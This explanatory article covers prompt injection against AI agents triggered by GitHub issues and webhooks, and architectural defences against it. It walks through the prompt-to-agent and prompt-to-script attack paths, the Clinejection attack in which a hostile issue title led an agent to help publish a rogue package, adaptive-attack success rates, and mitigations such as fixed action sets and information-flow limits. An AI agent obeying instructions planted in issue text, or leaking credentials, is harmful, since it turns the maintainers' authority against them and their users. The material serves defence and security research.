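# Architectural defences against prompt injection in AI agents triggered by external events

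## Why can an outside event take control of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. The tools are ordinary software that can, for example, search a mailbox, edit a file or send a payment. The model calls a tool by writing its name and the values to pass to it. The surrounding program then runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text, after which the model makes another call or stops.

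Many agents wait for a person to type a request. Others start when an event occurs outside the agent, such as the arrival of an email or a new entry in a project's bug tracker. Notice of the event often arrives by webhook, an automatic message from one service to another. The data that the event carries is its payload. The operator, the person or organisation that set up the agent, has already written a standing instruction, which is the task to perform whenever such an event occurs.

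An outside event can take control of an agent because outsiders write part of the event's payload. Anyone can send an email, for example, and if it contains text that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it using whatever tools the operator has supplied. In a prompt injection, text in the data an agent reads makes it act against the intent of its operator or user. Developers train models to ignore such text, and they design the surrounding system so that a model that follows it anyway can do little harm. The case for designing systems this way depends on how effective the training can be.

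### From a new issue to a label

GitHub is a site where programmers store and discuss code. On most public projects, anyone with an account can file an "issue", usually a bug report or a request, which someone then has to sort by adding labels such as "bug" or "documentation". Maintainers, the people who run a project, can automate this with GitHub Actions, a service built into the site. They write a workflow, a file that lists the steps to run when a given event occurs, and one of those steps can call an AI agent.

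*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a labelling workflow simplified from one in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The workflow file names the opening of an issue as its trigger. When a stranger opens an issue, GitHub assembles a payload that includes the issue's number, title and body, and starts the workflow. The file also specifies which GitHub users may trigger the agent, and in this example it allows everyone.

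The workflow has two jobs. The first gives Codex a prompt, most of which the maintainers wrote. It tells the agent to choose labels for the issue and return them as JSON, a structured format that programs can parse. The middle of the prompt has two placeholders, which GitHub replaces with the issue's title and body before the agent receives it. The agent therefore receives one continuous text, written partly by the maintainers and partly by the stranger who wrote the issue. It replies with a list of labels. The second job passes that reply to a short script, which extracts each label and runs a GitHub command to attach it to the issue.

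Normally, a crash report comes in and gets the label "bug". Wang and colleagues identify two places where a hostile issue could interfere with this process. The first is the prompt, which they call the "prompt-to-agent" path. If the model treats a sentence in the issue body as an instruction, the stranger who wrote it controls the agent. Agents in such workflows can often edit files, run commands or post comments, and they may inherit the workflow's access tokens and other credentials. The damage an attacker can do depends on everything the agent can access, even if the maintainers only wanted a label.

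The other path, "prompt-to-script", runs through the agent's reply. Even if the agent calls no tools and only returns its list of labels, the script still attaches whatever the list contains, so a stranger who influences the list is writing to the project's records with the maintainers' authority. With labels the harm is modest. For example, a report of a security hole might be marked as a question, and the people who filter for security reports would never open it. The harm would be much greater if the script used the agent's reply in a more powerful command.

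Wang and colleagues assume the attacker is an outside user or a low-privilege contributor who can open issues, comment and submit pull requests (proposed changes to the code), but cannot alter the workflow file, the project's settings or its stored secrets. The attack doesn't require compromising GitHub, the model's provider or the maintainers' accounts. Older attacks on workflows, known as script injection, required text that a command interpreter would accept as valid code. Here ordinary prose is enough, because a language model interprets it.

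### Who starts the run, and who is watching

Prompt injection also works against an assistant that summarises its user's inbox on request, because the assistant reads strangers' text. But the attacker has to plant the text and wait for the user to make a request that leads the assistant to read it. In the labelling workflow, filing an issue starts the run, so the attacker chooses when the agent runs and how many times. Ten issues make ten runs, each starting afresh. Wang and colleagues confirmed 496 exploitable vulnerabilities of this kind in the workflows of public repositories.

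The labelling workflow also runs without a user watching, so nobody may notice a successful attack until it has taken effect. In a chat window, the user will at least sometimes notice that the agent has departed from the request, and many products ask for confirmation before they send or delete anything. An operator can add an approval step to the workflow, but doing so gives up some of the automation.

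The way a task is written can also give outside text influence over the agent. A user's request is usually specific, such as finding the invoice from March and forwarding it to the accountant. A standing instruction has to cover events its author has never seen, so it leaves the particulars to the payload. An agent told to "choose labels for this issue" has to take account of what a stranger wrote in the issue, which makes an attacker's text hard to isolate. However, an operator who writes one task for a thousand runs can base defences on what those runs should need to do. The operator knows in advance, for example, that labelling an issue never requires publishing a software package.

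### What a signed webhook proves

The event in the labelling example never leaves GitHub. An operator who runs an agent on a separate server relies on a webhook instead, and anyone who discovers the server's address could send it a forged event. To detect forgeries, the operator and the sending service share a secret key. The service feeds the key and the message into a cryptographic function, commonly HMAC, and sends the resulting short code, called a signature, with the message. The server repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two codes differ. Nobody can feasibly produce a matching code without the key, and changing even one character of the message changes the code.

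A matching signature shows that the message came from a holder of the key, in practice the service, and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show that the text inside is safe to act on. When a stranger files a hostile issue, GitHub accurately copies the stranger's words into the payload and signs it, so the hostile text arrives with a valid signature.

A valid signature lets an operator who trusts GitHub rely only on the payload fields that GitHub fills in, such as the issue's number and its author's account name. The title and body deserve only as much trust as the person who wrote them, which on a public project means none by default. The signature covers both kinds of field, so a server that treats it as proof that the contents are trustworthy also trusts text that an attacker could have written.

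### Why SQL injection had a cure

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places prompt injection in a known family of software vulnerabilities that appear wherever one channel carries both commands and data with no structural boundary between them. SQL injection is the most similar of these. The programmer Simon Willison made the comparison in 2022, when he named prompt injection.

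Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. A web shop might look up customers by taking the name a visitor types into a form and pasting it, between quotation marks, into a ready-made SQL command. If the typed text contains a quotation mark, the database treats the name as ending there and parses the rest as SQL, which lets the visitor write commands. The shop can try to reject suspicious input, but then it has to guess every form an attack might take.

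The lasting fix was the parameterised query. The program first sends the database a command with a blank in it, which the database parses into a fixed structure. The program then supplies the customer's name, which fills the blank as a value and is never parsed as SQL. Even if a visitor types valid SQL, the database only searches for a customer with that name. Narisetty and colleagues write that "detection lost and structure won". They describe the same pattern in cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as code on a web page. Developers contained it by encoding text on output and restricting where a page may load code from.

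Parameterised queries work because SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser tell with certainty which part of a statement is the command and which part is a value. A language model has no such parser. It receives one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text, and computes from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next. The maintainers' request for labels and the stranger's issue body are in the same sequence and are processed in the same way. Developers insert markers to show where each party's message begins and ends, and they train models to give some segments more authority than others. This training produces a learned tendency, but no component blocks a sentence in the issue body from working as an instruction, whereas in a parameterised query the customer's name cannot reach the parser. Putting the issue text between delimiters, with a warning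 to treat it as data, may help somewhat, but the delimiters and the warning are also text in the sequence.

Even the ideal boundary between data and instructions is unclear. Someone who writes in an issue that the problem lies in the documentation is giving a labelling agent evidence about the right label and, in a way, asking for that label. The agent should take this into account, but should ignore a sentence that tells it to do something else entirely. No grammar can capture the difference, because it depends on what the sentences mean and what the maintainers would have wanted.

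Egor Zverev and colleagues have measured how well models separate instructions from data. According to a summary by Narisetty and colleagues, the models kept no usable separation, and neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) reliably produced one. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the separation has to come from outside the model. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, since tests of existing models cannot rule out a future model built differently, and they list the cure for prompt injection as an open problem. The conclusion seems sound for an operator choosing among today's models, though the size of the remaining problem has changed a great deal in the past year.

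### How much resistance training buys

Studies in this field often report two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes correctly. Both are needed because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate tasks.

Researchers mostly test agent defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, a Slack chat system, a bank and a travel agency) and gives the agent 97 legitimate tasks across them. The team also wrote 27 hostile goals and paired each with every task in the same setting, which gives 629 attack cases. In each case, a tool returns hostile text to the agent while it works. Code then checks the simulated environment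 to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

AgentDojo has two limits. First, it uses a fixed set of attacks, so a good score shows resistance only to those attacks. Adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence they face, can succeed far more often. Narisetty and colleagues note that such attacks broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Second, every AgentDojo task begins with a user's request, so it resembles the inbox assistant more than the labelling workflow.

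Model developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and recent results are good. The security firm Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of indirect injection, in which the hostile text arrives in content the agent reads while working. The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card.

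Small models matter too, since few operators would pay for a flagship model to label bug reports. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes progress there as well, with Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for quick, repetitive work.

OpenAI's models remain more vulnerable to indirect prompt injection than to direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the company's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness against direct injection, where the hostile text comes in the user's own message, and 97.13% against indirect injection. The failure rate for indirect injection is therefore 2.87%, nearly 300 times the rate for direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks on the previous generation also succeeded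 more often when they arrived through tools and external content.

The labelling workflow fits neither heading neatly. An outsider wrote the text, as in an indirect attack, but the workflow places it inside the prompt, where a user's own words would normally go. This position may make the workflow more vulnerable. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 became more resistant to injection through web pages and tools but less resistant to injection through text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also lists pasted text in user messages as an area where the model behaves differently from Opus 5. An issue body that GitHub has substituted into a prompt looks a lot like pasted text, so an operator who read only the scores for web pages and tools could overestimate how well such a workflow would resist prompt injection.

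Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, is an older but clear example. Narisetty and colleagues cite its results against an adaptive attacker in coding environments: 4.7% success at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate rose more slowly, presumably because attacks succeeded early in some test scenarios and kept failing in others, so nobody could have calculated the hundred-attempt rate from the single-attempt one. The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat's review of the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 reports no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without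 extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the two-hundredth.

Against that background, an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts is a real improvement, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The rate after 150 attempts is unknown, and a stranger on GitHub can file more than 15 issues. Filing 150 in an afternoon would probably attract attention, but an attacker could avoid that by spreading them over many projects. For browser agents, even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, which they are not, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor's own benchmark of long business tasks, still reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

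Some operators can accept a failure rate of this size, for example if the worst outcome is a wrong label that a maintainer can remove. It is much harder to accept when the agent holds a credential that can publish software, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and can keep rewording the issue until that happens. Narisetty and colleagues point out that, for Opus 4.5, a defence of this sort reduces incidents without bounding them, and this is still true at lower failure rates.

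### Moving the decision out of the model

Narisetty and colleagues treat prompt injection in an agent with tools as an authorisation problem, in which the system must control which actions it allows, regardless of what text the model has read. Three design ideas take this approach, and all rely on ordinary code for enforcement. An operator can give the agent a fixed action set, a list of permitted actions chosen before the event, so that the labelling agent can only add labels from the project's own list. A system can fix the whole plan before any model reads the event text, so that the stranger's words can fill in a value but can't add a step. Or it can give each piece of data an origin label, a tag kept outside the model that records where the value came from, and check those tags before allowing a tool call.

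## How many event-driven agents are exposed, and what harm has followed?

Many agents that respond to events run on private systems, where outsiders cannot count them. But anyone can read the workflow files in public GitHub repositories and see which events start an agent, what text goes into its prompt and what happens to its reply. Wang and colleagues surveyed these files on a large scale, and the labelling example comes from their study.

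Most maintainers who use a model call it through an action, a reusable component that someone else has published, and fill in settings such as the prompt rather than write the code themselves. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions, nearly all from the "AI-assisted" category of GitHub's marketplace. They had a language model classify each one from its settings file and documentation, then checked a sample of 100 by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. Of these actions, 160 run agents that can call tools, 572 send text to a model and return its reply, and 301 don't use a language model.

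Only 21 of the actions have a setting that controls who can start the model. That is under 3%, even excluding the 301 that contain no model. A workflow without this setting can still be safe, because maintainers can write the same check into the workflow file, but few do.

### Following a stranger's text through a workflow

To find the exposed workflows, the team built TaintAWI, a program that reads workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, an established way of finding injection flaws. The program marks as tainted every value an outsider can write, then tracks each one wherever the workflow copies it. It raises an alert if a tainted value reaches a dangerous place without being checked.

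The tainted values include the titles and bodies of issues and pull requests, comments, branch names and commit messages. TaintAWI turns each workflow into a graph whose nodes are values and steps, and whose edges show where data or execution can pass between them. In the labelling workflow, one edge leads from the issue body to Codex's prompt. Because Codex is an agent with tools, TaintAWI reports a prompt-to-agent flaw there.

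A prompt-to-script flaw is harder to trace because nobody can calculate how a model's reply depends on each part of its prompt. TaintAWI therefore treats everything the model returns as tainted if the prompt is tainted. In the example, the taint passes from Codex's reply to the second job, then into the script's list of labels and finally into the command that edits the issue. When Wang and colleagues switched this rule off, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 cases they had confirmed.

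TaintAWI then discards any path that an outsider cannot use, for example because the workflow runs only for named users or waits for a maintainer's approval. A list of permitted users that admits everyone, like the one in the labelling workflow, doesn't count as a check. Neither does a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions.

The team ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories and found a tainted path in 881. An effective check blocked the path in 362 of these, nearly always through a setting in the action; only 56 workflows had a check written by the maintainers. The team reviewed the remaining 519 alerts by hand, rejected 23 as false alarms and confirmed 496 as exploitable. Other people had already reported 153 of these, which remained unfixed, and 343 were new. The whole scan took about twelve minutes and used little more than one processor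 core on average, so an attacker would need few resources to run a similar one.

### What "exploitable" means in the survey

Each of the 496 confirmed workflows meets two conditions. Text from an outsider can reach an agent's prompt, or can influence a model's reply that a later step uses in a sensitive operation, and no access check keeps the outsider from starting that process. The team confirmed this by reviewing the workflows. Their definition doesn't require that any particular model obey the injected text, so a workflow whose design leaves the outcome to the model counts even if that model resists almost every attack.

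Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some paths may be hard to exploit in practice, for example because a secret is unavailable or the workflow fails whenever it runs. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this uncertainty with an open-source framework that creates temporary repositories and tests injection in live GitHub Actions workflows.

The possible damage in the 496 cases also ranges from minor to serious. In 391 of them, the workflow could change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment. In 307 it could run shell commands or other tools, and in 81 it could write files. Many cases fall into more than one group.

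Some of the exposed workflows hardly matter. Of the 343 new cases, 156 were in repositories with no GitHub stars (a kind of public bookmark) and no record of a successful workflow run, so many probably belong to abandoned or experimental projects. The team gave priority to the other 187, which had at least one star or a successful run. But the list also includes OpenAI's Codex, with about 75,000 stars, and Google's example workflow for its Gemini agent.

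Of the 187 priority cases, 102 were in repositories with no private channel for reporting security flaws. The team withheld the details of these cases and asked the maintainers to set up a channel. It formally reported the other 85. By the time the team wrote up the study, maintainers had sent 26 responses and had accepted or fixed 24 cases. Those who didn't respond may have disagreed with the reports or may never have read them.

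The survey misses some exposed agents. Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to leave the issue's text out of the prompt, pass only its number, and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This may help, since recent models are less likely to follow instructions in tool results than in pasted text. But the agent still reads the stranger's text, and the workflow file no longer contains a path for TaintAWI to trace. The survey also does not cover agents that answer email or receive webhooks on a company's own server.

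### Where the exposed workflows are

Of the 496 cases, 419 are prompt-to-script flaws and 103 are prompt-to-agent flaws, with 26 counted in both groups. Issue titles and bodies are the source in 429 cases. Most of the cases don't involve an agent with powerful tools, since 393 involve GitHub's ai-inference action, which has no tools and only returns a model's reply. Workflow authors seem to have treated that reply as safe because the model could only write text.

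The study's counts for five widely used actions show how unevenly the cases are spread:

| Action | Workflows using it | Has a setting for who can start it | Confirmed cases | Cases per 100 workflows |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| claude-code-action (Anthropic) | 5,212 | Yes | 13 | 0.2 |
| ai-inference (GitHub) | 795 | No | 393 | 49.4 |
| codex-action (OpenAI) | 492 | Yes | 14 | 2.8 |
| run-gemini-cli (Google) | 244 | No | 31 | 12.7 |
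| claude-code-base-action (Anthropic) | 227 | No | 20 | 8.8 |

The two actions with an access setting have much lower rates, which fits the study's argument that publishers should build the check into the action. But the setting may not explain the whole difference. People use these actions for different jobs, and the low figure for claude-code-action may partly reflect agents that fetch the text themselves.

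Copied workflows account for part of the high figure for ai-inference. GitHub publishes starter workflows for maintainers to reuse, and one uses a model to summarise each new issue and posts the summary as a comment. In the original version, GitHub inserted the model's reply into the text of a shell command before the shell parsed it. A stranger who influenced the summary could get part of it to run as code, with a token that could write to the project's issues. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the reply as the value of a variable, so the shell no longer parsed it as code. But the correction didn't reach existing copies, and 93 of TaintAWI's 519 alerts came from workflows that still used the old version.

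Google's example workflow had a subtler flaw. It gave Gemini a batch of open issues and asked for a list of issue numbers with labels for each. The workflow checked the labels but not whether each number belonged to the batch. A hostile issue could therefore change the labels on an issue or pull request outside the batch. More than 100 other workflows had adopted this example or a close variant before Google fixed it.

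### Why ordinary scanners miss most of these flaws

Maintainers can check their own workflows for flaws with automated scanners. Wang and colleagues compared TaintAWI with four of these, including GitHub's code analysis engine CodeQL and a rule set from the security company Aikido. Each of the four raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts, but none found more than 78 of the 496 confirmed cases. They stopped tracking tainted text once it reached the prompt, so they missed every prompt-to-script flaw.

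The comparison favours TaintAWI, because all 496 cases came from its own alerts. The team also did not give the other scanners the rule that treats a model's reply as tainted, which they regarded as part of their own contribution. To find cases TaintAWI had missed, they reviewed 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised, and found 13 real flaws. At that rate, the remaining alerts might contain about 65 to 190 more, depending on how much the scanners' alerts overlap. GitHub announced code scanning for AI applications in October 2026, five months after the study, so the CodeQL result does not reflect it.

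### PromptPwnd: a demonstration

Aikido had drawn attention to the problem a few months before the survey, with findings it called PromptPwnd. Underhill (2025) reported them on 4 December 2025 in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* lists Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub AI Inference among the tools involved, in workflows on GitHub and GitLab.

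Outsiders could reach these agents through issues, pull requests and commits, whose text went straight into the prompt. The Decoder reported that the agents often had permission to run shell commands or modify the repository, so a successful injection could leak secrets or alter a workflow. As in the labelling example, nothing separated a stranger's text from the agent's permissions.

PromptPwnd was a demonstration, and Aikido's tests found that at least five Fortune 500 companies were exposed. Google's Gemini CLI repository was also vulnerable, and Google patched it within four days. CyberScoop quotes Daelman as calling the attack chain "practical, exploitable, and already present" in real workflows. The quote describes the flaw and is not evidence that criminals had used it.

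### Clinejection: a real attack

Two months later, attackers did use a flaw of this kind. The maintainers of Cline, an AI coding tool, had set up an agent to sort new issues in the project's repository. According to Willison (2026), the workflow ran claude-code-action whenever any user opened an issue, and put the issue's title in the prompt. The agent could read and write files and run arbitrary commands through Bash, which is far more access than sorting issues requires.

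The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the vulnerability on 9 February 2026. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited it eight days later and published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers install software. This version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the machines of developers who updated during the next eight hours.

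Taking over an agent that sorts issues shouldn't let anyone release software, but two other weaknesses allowed the attack to go further. One was the GitHub Actions cache, which stores files from one run for later runs to reuse. If a job exposed to strangers can write to a cache that a release job later reads, a stranger can influence the release job even though the two jobs have different permissions. The other was how the project handled its publishing credentials. Snyk points out that all of these weaknesses were already well understood, and that the combination was new.

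Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports about 4,000 downloads before the package was removed. The number of developer machines affected may be lower than the title claims, because automated build systems also download packages and one developer may install a package more than once. Even so, 4,000 downloads is a large number for an attack that began with an issue title. OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent, but an attacker with the same access could have distributed software built to steal data.

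SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that Cline's maintainers revoked the stolen token and removed the workflow that used an agent to sort issues. Removing it closed this route of attack but also ended the automated sorting. The maintainers also switched to a publishing method that doesn't rely on a long-lived token, so a future intruder would have no permanent publishing credential to steal.

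### Attacks that needed no language model

Some attacks on GitHub workflows in 2026 resemble these cases but relied on older flaws. Openwall (2026) carried a warning on 1 March about "hackerbot-claw", an automated campaign that searched public repositories for insecure workflows, ran code in them and stole credentials. Orca Security lists attempts through a branch name, a file name and a script, and one AI-related attempt against the ambient-code/platform project. An attack is a prompt injection if a model, rather than an ordinary interpreter, reads the hostile text, whether or not the attacker used automation.

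Researchers at the security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments posted in a campaign on 1 September. They were spread across 61 public repositories, including those for Podman, MLflow and Homebrew's application catalogue. The attacker posted 77 of the items in 43 minutes and the other six within the next two minutes. The posts came from 74 accounts, many with a real history of development work, so Radware concluded that the attacker had probably taken those accounts over. The researchers suspect a single person. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises The Register's account of the findings.

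The Radware team found the campaign while studying prompt injection, but the attack was ordinary script injection, which works only if a workflow pastes event text directly into shell code. The injected command collected the job's environment variables, which often include access tokens, and tried to send them to the attacker's server. The attacker hid the command in an HTML comment. GitHub leaves such comments out when it displays an issue, so a maintainer reading the page would have seen nothing unusual, but the workflow still received the raw text.

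Radware found evidence in workflow logs that the command had run in two of the 61 repositories. The researchers could not establish whether the attacker gained write access, changed any code or affected anyone who used the software. Even this small number of known successes is concerning because the attacker spent very little effort on each target and needed no prior access to any of them.

A workflow can prevent script injection by passing an issue's title to the shell as the value of a variable, which would have protected it from the September campaign. But if it then puts that title into an agent's prompt, it is still open to the kind of attack that hit Cline. Limiting an intruder's access helps in both situations. Owen reports that the Radware researchers recommend giving workflows as few permissions as possible and keeping those that outsiders can trigger separate from jobs with elevated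 access.

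## What does a fixed set of actions prevent?

Reducing a workflow's permissions limits what an attacker can reach. An operator can go further and allow the agent only a short list of actions. Ordinary code enforces this list regardless of what the model writes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict form of this, the action-selector pattern. It is one of six designs in the paper, all of which trade some of an agent's versatility for resistance to prompt injection.

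In an action selector, the developer writes the list of actions in advance. The model reads a request in ordinary language and picks from the list. Code then runs the chosen action without returning the result to the model. The paper's example is a customer-service chatbot with three actions: fetching a link to the customer's last order, sending the customer to the password settings page, and sending the customer to the payment settings page. An action can also be a template, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill.

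Because results may contain hostile text, the model doesn't see them. Another of the paper's cases is an assistant that finds and sorts files on a user's computer, where an attacker controls the contents or names of some files. If the assistant only translates the user's request into ready-made commands, nothing in those files reaches the model, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the design "trivially immune" to prompt injection. But this assistant can't look inside a file to judge whether it concerns taxes, which was the reason for using a model in the first place, and whoever writes the commands has to do most of the work.

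### When the request comes from a stranger

This immunity assumes that the request comes from a trusted user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an action selector can still receive an injection through the user's message, either because the user is malicious or has pasted in text from an attacker's website. For a public chatbot, they suggest deleting the message before the model writes its answer. The message can then influence which action runs, but not the wording of the reply.

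An event-triggered agent usually breaks the assumption. Maintainers could rebuild the labelling workflow as an action selector by removing the agent's tools, having the model choose one of five labels, and letting a script apply it. The model would never see the result, but it would still read the stranger's text, because it has to read the issue to choose a label.

The fixed list remains useful. The script can only add labels, so the agent can't publish a package even if the model obeys every injection, no matter how a stranger words an issue or how many times they try. The stranger may still control which permitted action runs. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argues that we should assume anyone who gets text into a model's prompt has complete control of its output, including its tool calls.

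An operator who accepts Willison's view can judge a list of allowed actions by imagining that the stranger picks from it directly. Most projects could let strangers label their own bug reports, but few could let them decide whether to merge their own code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a chatbot that compares each message with a list of expected requests and runs a listed request if it is similar enough. An attacker can manipulate the comparison, but the result is acceptable if every request on the list is safe to run.

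### Limits on actions, arguments and frequency

Each action takes arguments, which are the values the agent passes to it. An agent that can only add labels can still relabel the whole project if it can supply any issue number and any label name. Google's example workflow had part of this weakness because it didn't check the issue numbers.

The workflow that Wang and colleagues simplified from the Codex repository avoids that mistake, because its script uses the issue number that GitHub puts in the payload. The script handles label names less securely, because it tries to apply every name in the model's reply. An added check could discard any name that isn't one of the five permitted labels. The stranger could then influence only which of those labels are applied to their own issue.

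Arguments matter even more when the tools are general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even if a list permits only searching for files and moving them, an injection could make the agent find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. To prevent this, the operator would also have to restrict which folders the commands can use.

The operator can also limit how often an action runs. One wrong label is a nuisance, but a thousand hostile issues could bury the real bug reports and run up a large bill for the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) lists higher operating costs among an attacker's possible goals. Checking each call separately doesn't help, because every call may be legitimate, so the code has to count runs, for example per account per day. A per-account limit is still weak against someone with many accounts,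 like the attacker who used 74 in the September campaign.

### What a free-text argument lets through

Suppose the maintainers also want the agent to reply to each issue. They add one action, "post a comment", whose main argument is the comment's text, which can contain anything. A stranger who controls that text can make the project's account publish a false statement or a link to a malicious site. If the agent has read anything private, the comment can disclose it.

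The comment may also reach another agent, perhaps one with more permissions that reads only text from the project's own accounts. An injection in the comment would then get past that restriction. For these reasons, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues require that an agent's output not leak information, for instance through embedded links, or manipulate what agents do later. Human approval is an imperfect safeguard because, as they note, an email draft can hide private data in characters that don't appear on the screen, so even a careful reviewer might approve it.

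A length limit reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. For a coding agent that needs outside documentation, the same paper suggests converting it into a strict format, with method names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that even this is safe, since a creative attacker might fit something harmful into a name of that length. A safer option for the labelling agent would be to have the model choose from a few comments written by the maintainers.

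### Measuring influence in bits

A label can carry far less information than a comment. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. One label out of five carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A 500-character comment containing only lower-case letters and spaces can carry nearly 2,400 bits, about a thousand times as much.

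This way of measuring influence is older than AI agents. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider use "contamination" to mean the amount of untrusted information that reaches a trusted output. They treat it as the counterpart of leakage, the amount of secret information that reaches a public output.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft apply the idea in an agent design called FIDES. They rank types of value by how much information each can carry. A Boolean (true or false) carries the least, a choice from a fixed list can carry more, and free text has no fixed limit. A rule can therefore let the agent act on a Boolean from an untrusted email, because the email's influence is limited to one bit, but stop the agent from acting on free text from the same email.

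In one example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar entry. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads the emails and answers true or false. The software enforces this format through constrained decoding, which stops the model from producing any token that would break it. The planner, the model that chooses the actions, receives only this answer. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planner. A hostile email therefore couldn't add a step that forwards the user's inbox, though it could still cause the agent to create a false meeting with details chosen by the attacker.

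The bound grows with the number of events. Over *n* events with *k* options each, an attacker can convey at most *n* log₂ *k* bits. For the labelling agent, 100 issues carry at most about 232 bits, enough for 29 characters in an eight-bit encoding. If the agent can apply any combination of the five labels, each issue has 32 possible outcomes and carries up to five bits, so 100 issues carry at most 500 bits. Labels on separate issues can't combine into a command unless another program or model reads them together.

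*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a case in which repetition does matter, though it concerns secrecy rather than influence. In CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, whether the security policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. That would be a small leak if it happened once, but the surrounding program retries after a failure, so an attacker can repeat the process and recover the whole secret one bit at a time. An operator who relies on each run being limited to a few bits therefore also needs to limit the number of runs.

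### When one option is dangerous

Counting bits shows how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, but not how bad those outcomes are. Suppose one of the five labels causes another workflow to run a contributor's code with access to the project's secrets. The stranger's influence is still at most 2.3 bits, which is enough to select that label. An agent that answers only "approve" or "hold" when a payment request arrives gives an outsider at most one bit, but a single wrong approval could cost a lot of money.

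FIDES has a similar problem when its quarantined model chooses from a list of tasks. Costa and colleagues give the example of scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. Forwarding could be much more harmful than the other two, depending on the email and the recipient, but the bit count is the same whichever task the model chooses.

Costa and colleagues argue that a Boolean is unlikely to lead to a prompt injection. This is convincing for the planner, since the word "true" contains no instruction it could follow. But an incorrect "true" can still cause harm if a consequential action depends on it. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell, in any given run, whether a value allowed through this way is the harmless case the designers intended or a real leak.

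The published tests of FIDES don't settle the matter because Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they tested. They left it out because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

### Replacing text with numbers and choices

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested a restriction of this kind in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. One agent reads the untrusted text, and another takes the actions. The first agent can pass the second only whole numbers, decimals, Booleans and choices from a list that the developer has vetted.

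Their most demanding test involved an agent that fixes bugs reported in GitHub issues. The reader studies the issue and explores the code. It then selects the type of bug from about fifty categories, rates the difficulty of the repair, and identifies relevant code by file number and line number. A planning agent, which never sees the issue, uses these details to explore the code itself and writes three repair plans. A model that has seen the issue compares the plans, but returns only the number of the best one. The final agent carries out that plan on a clean copy of the code.

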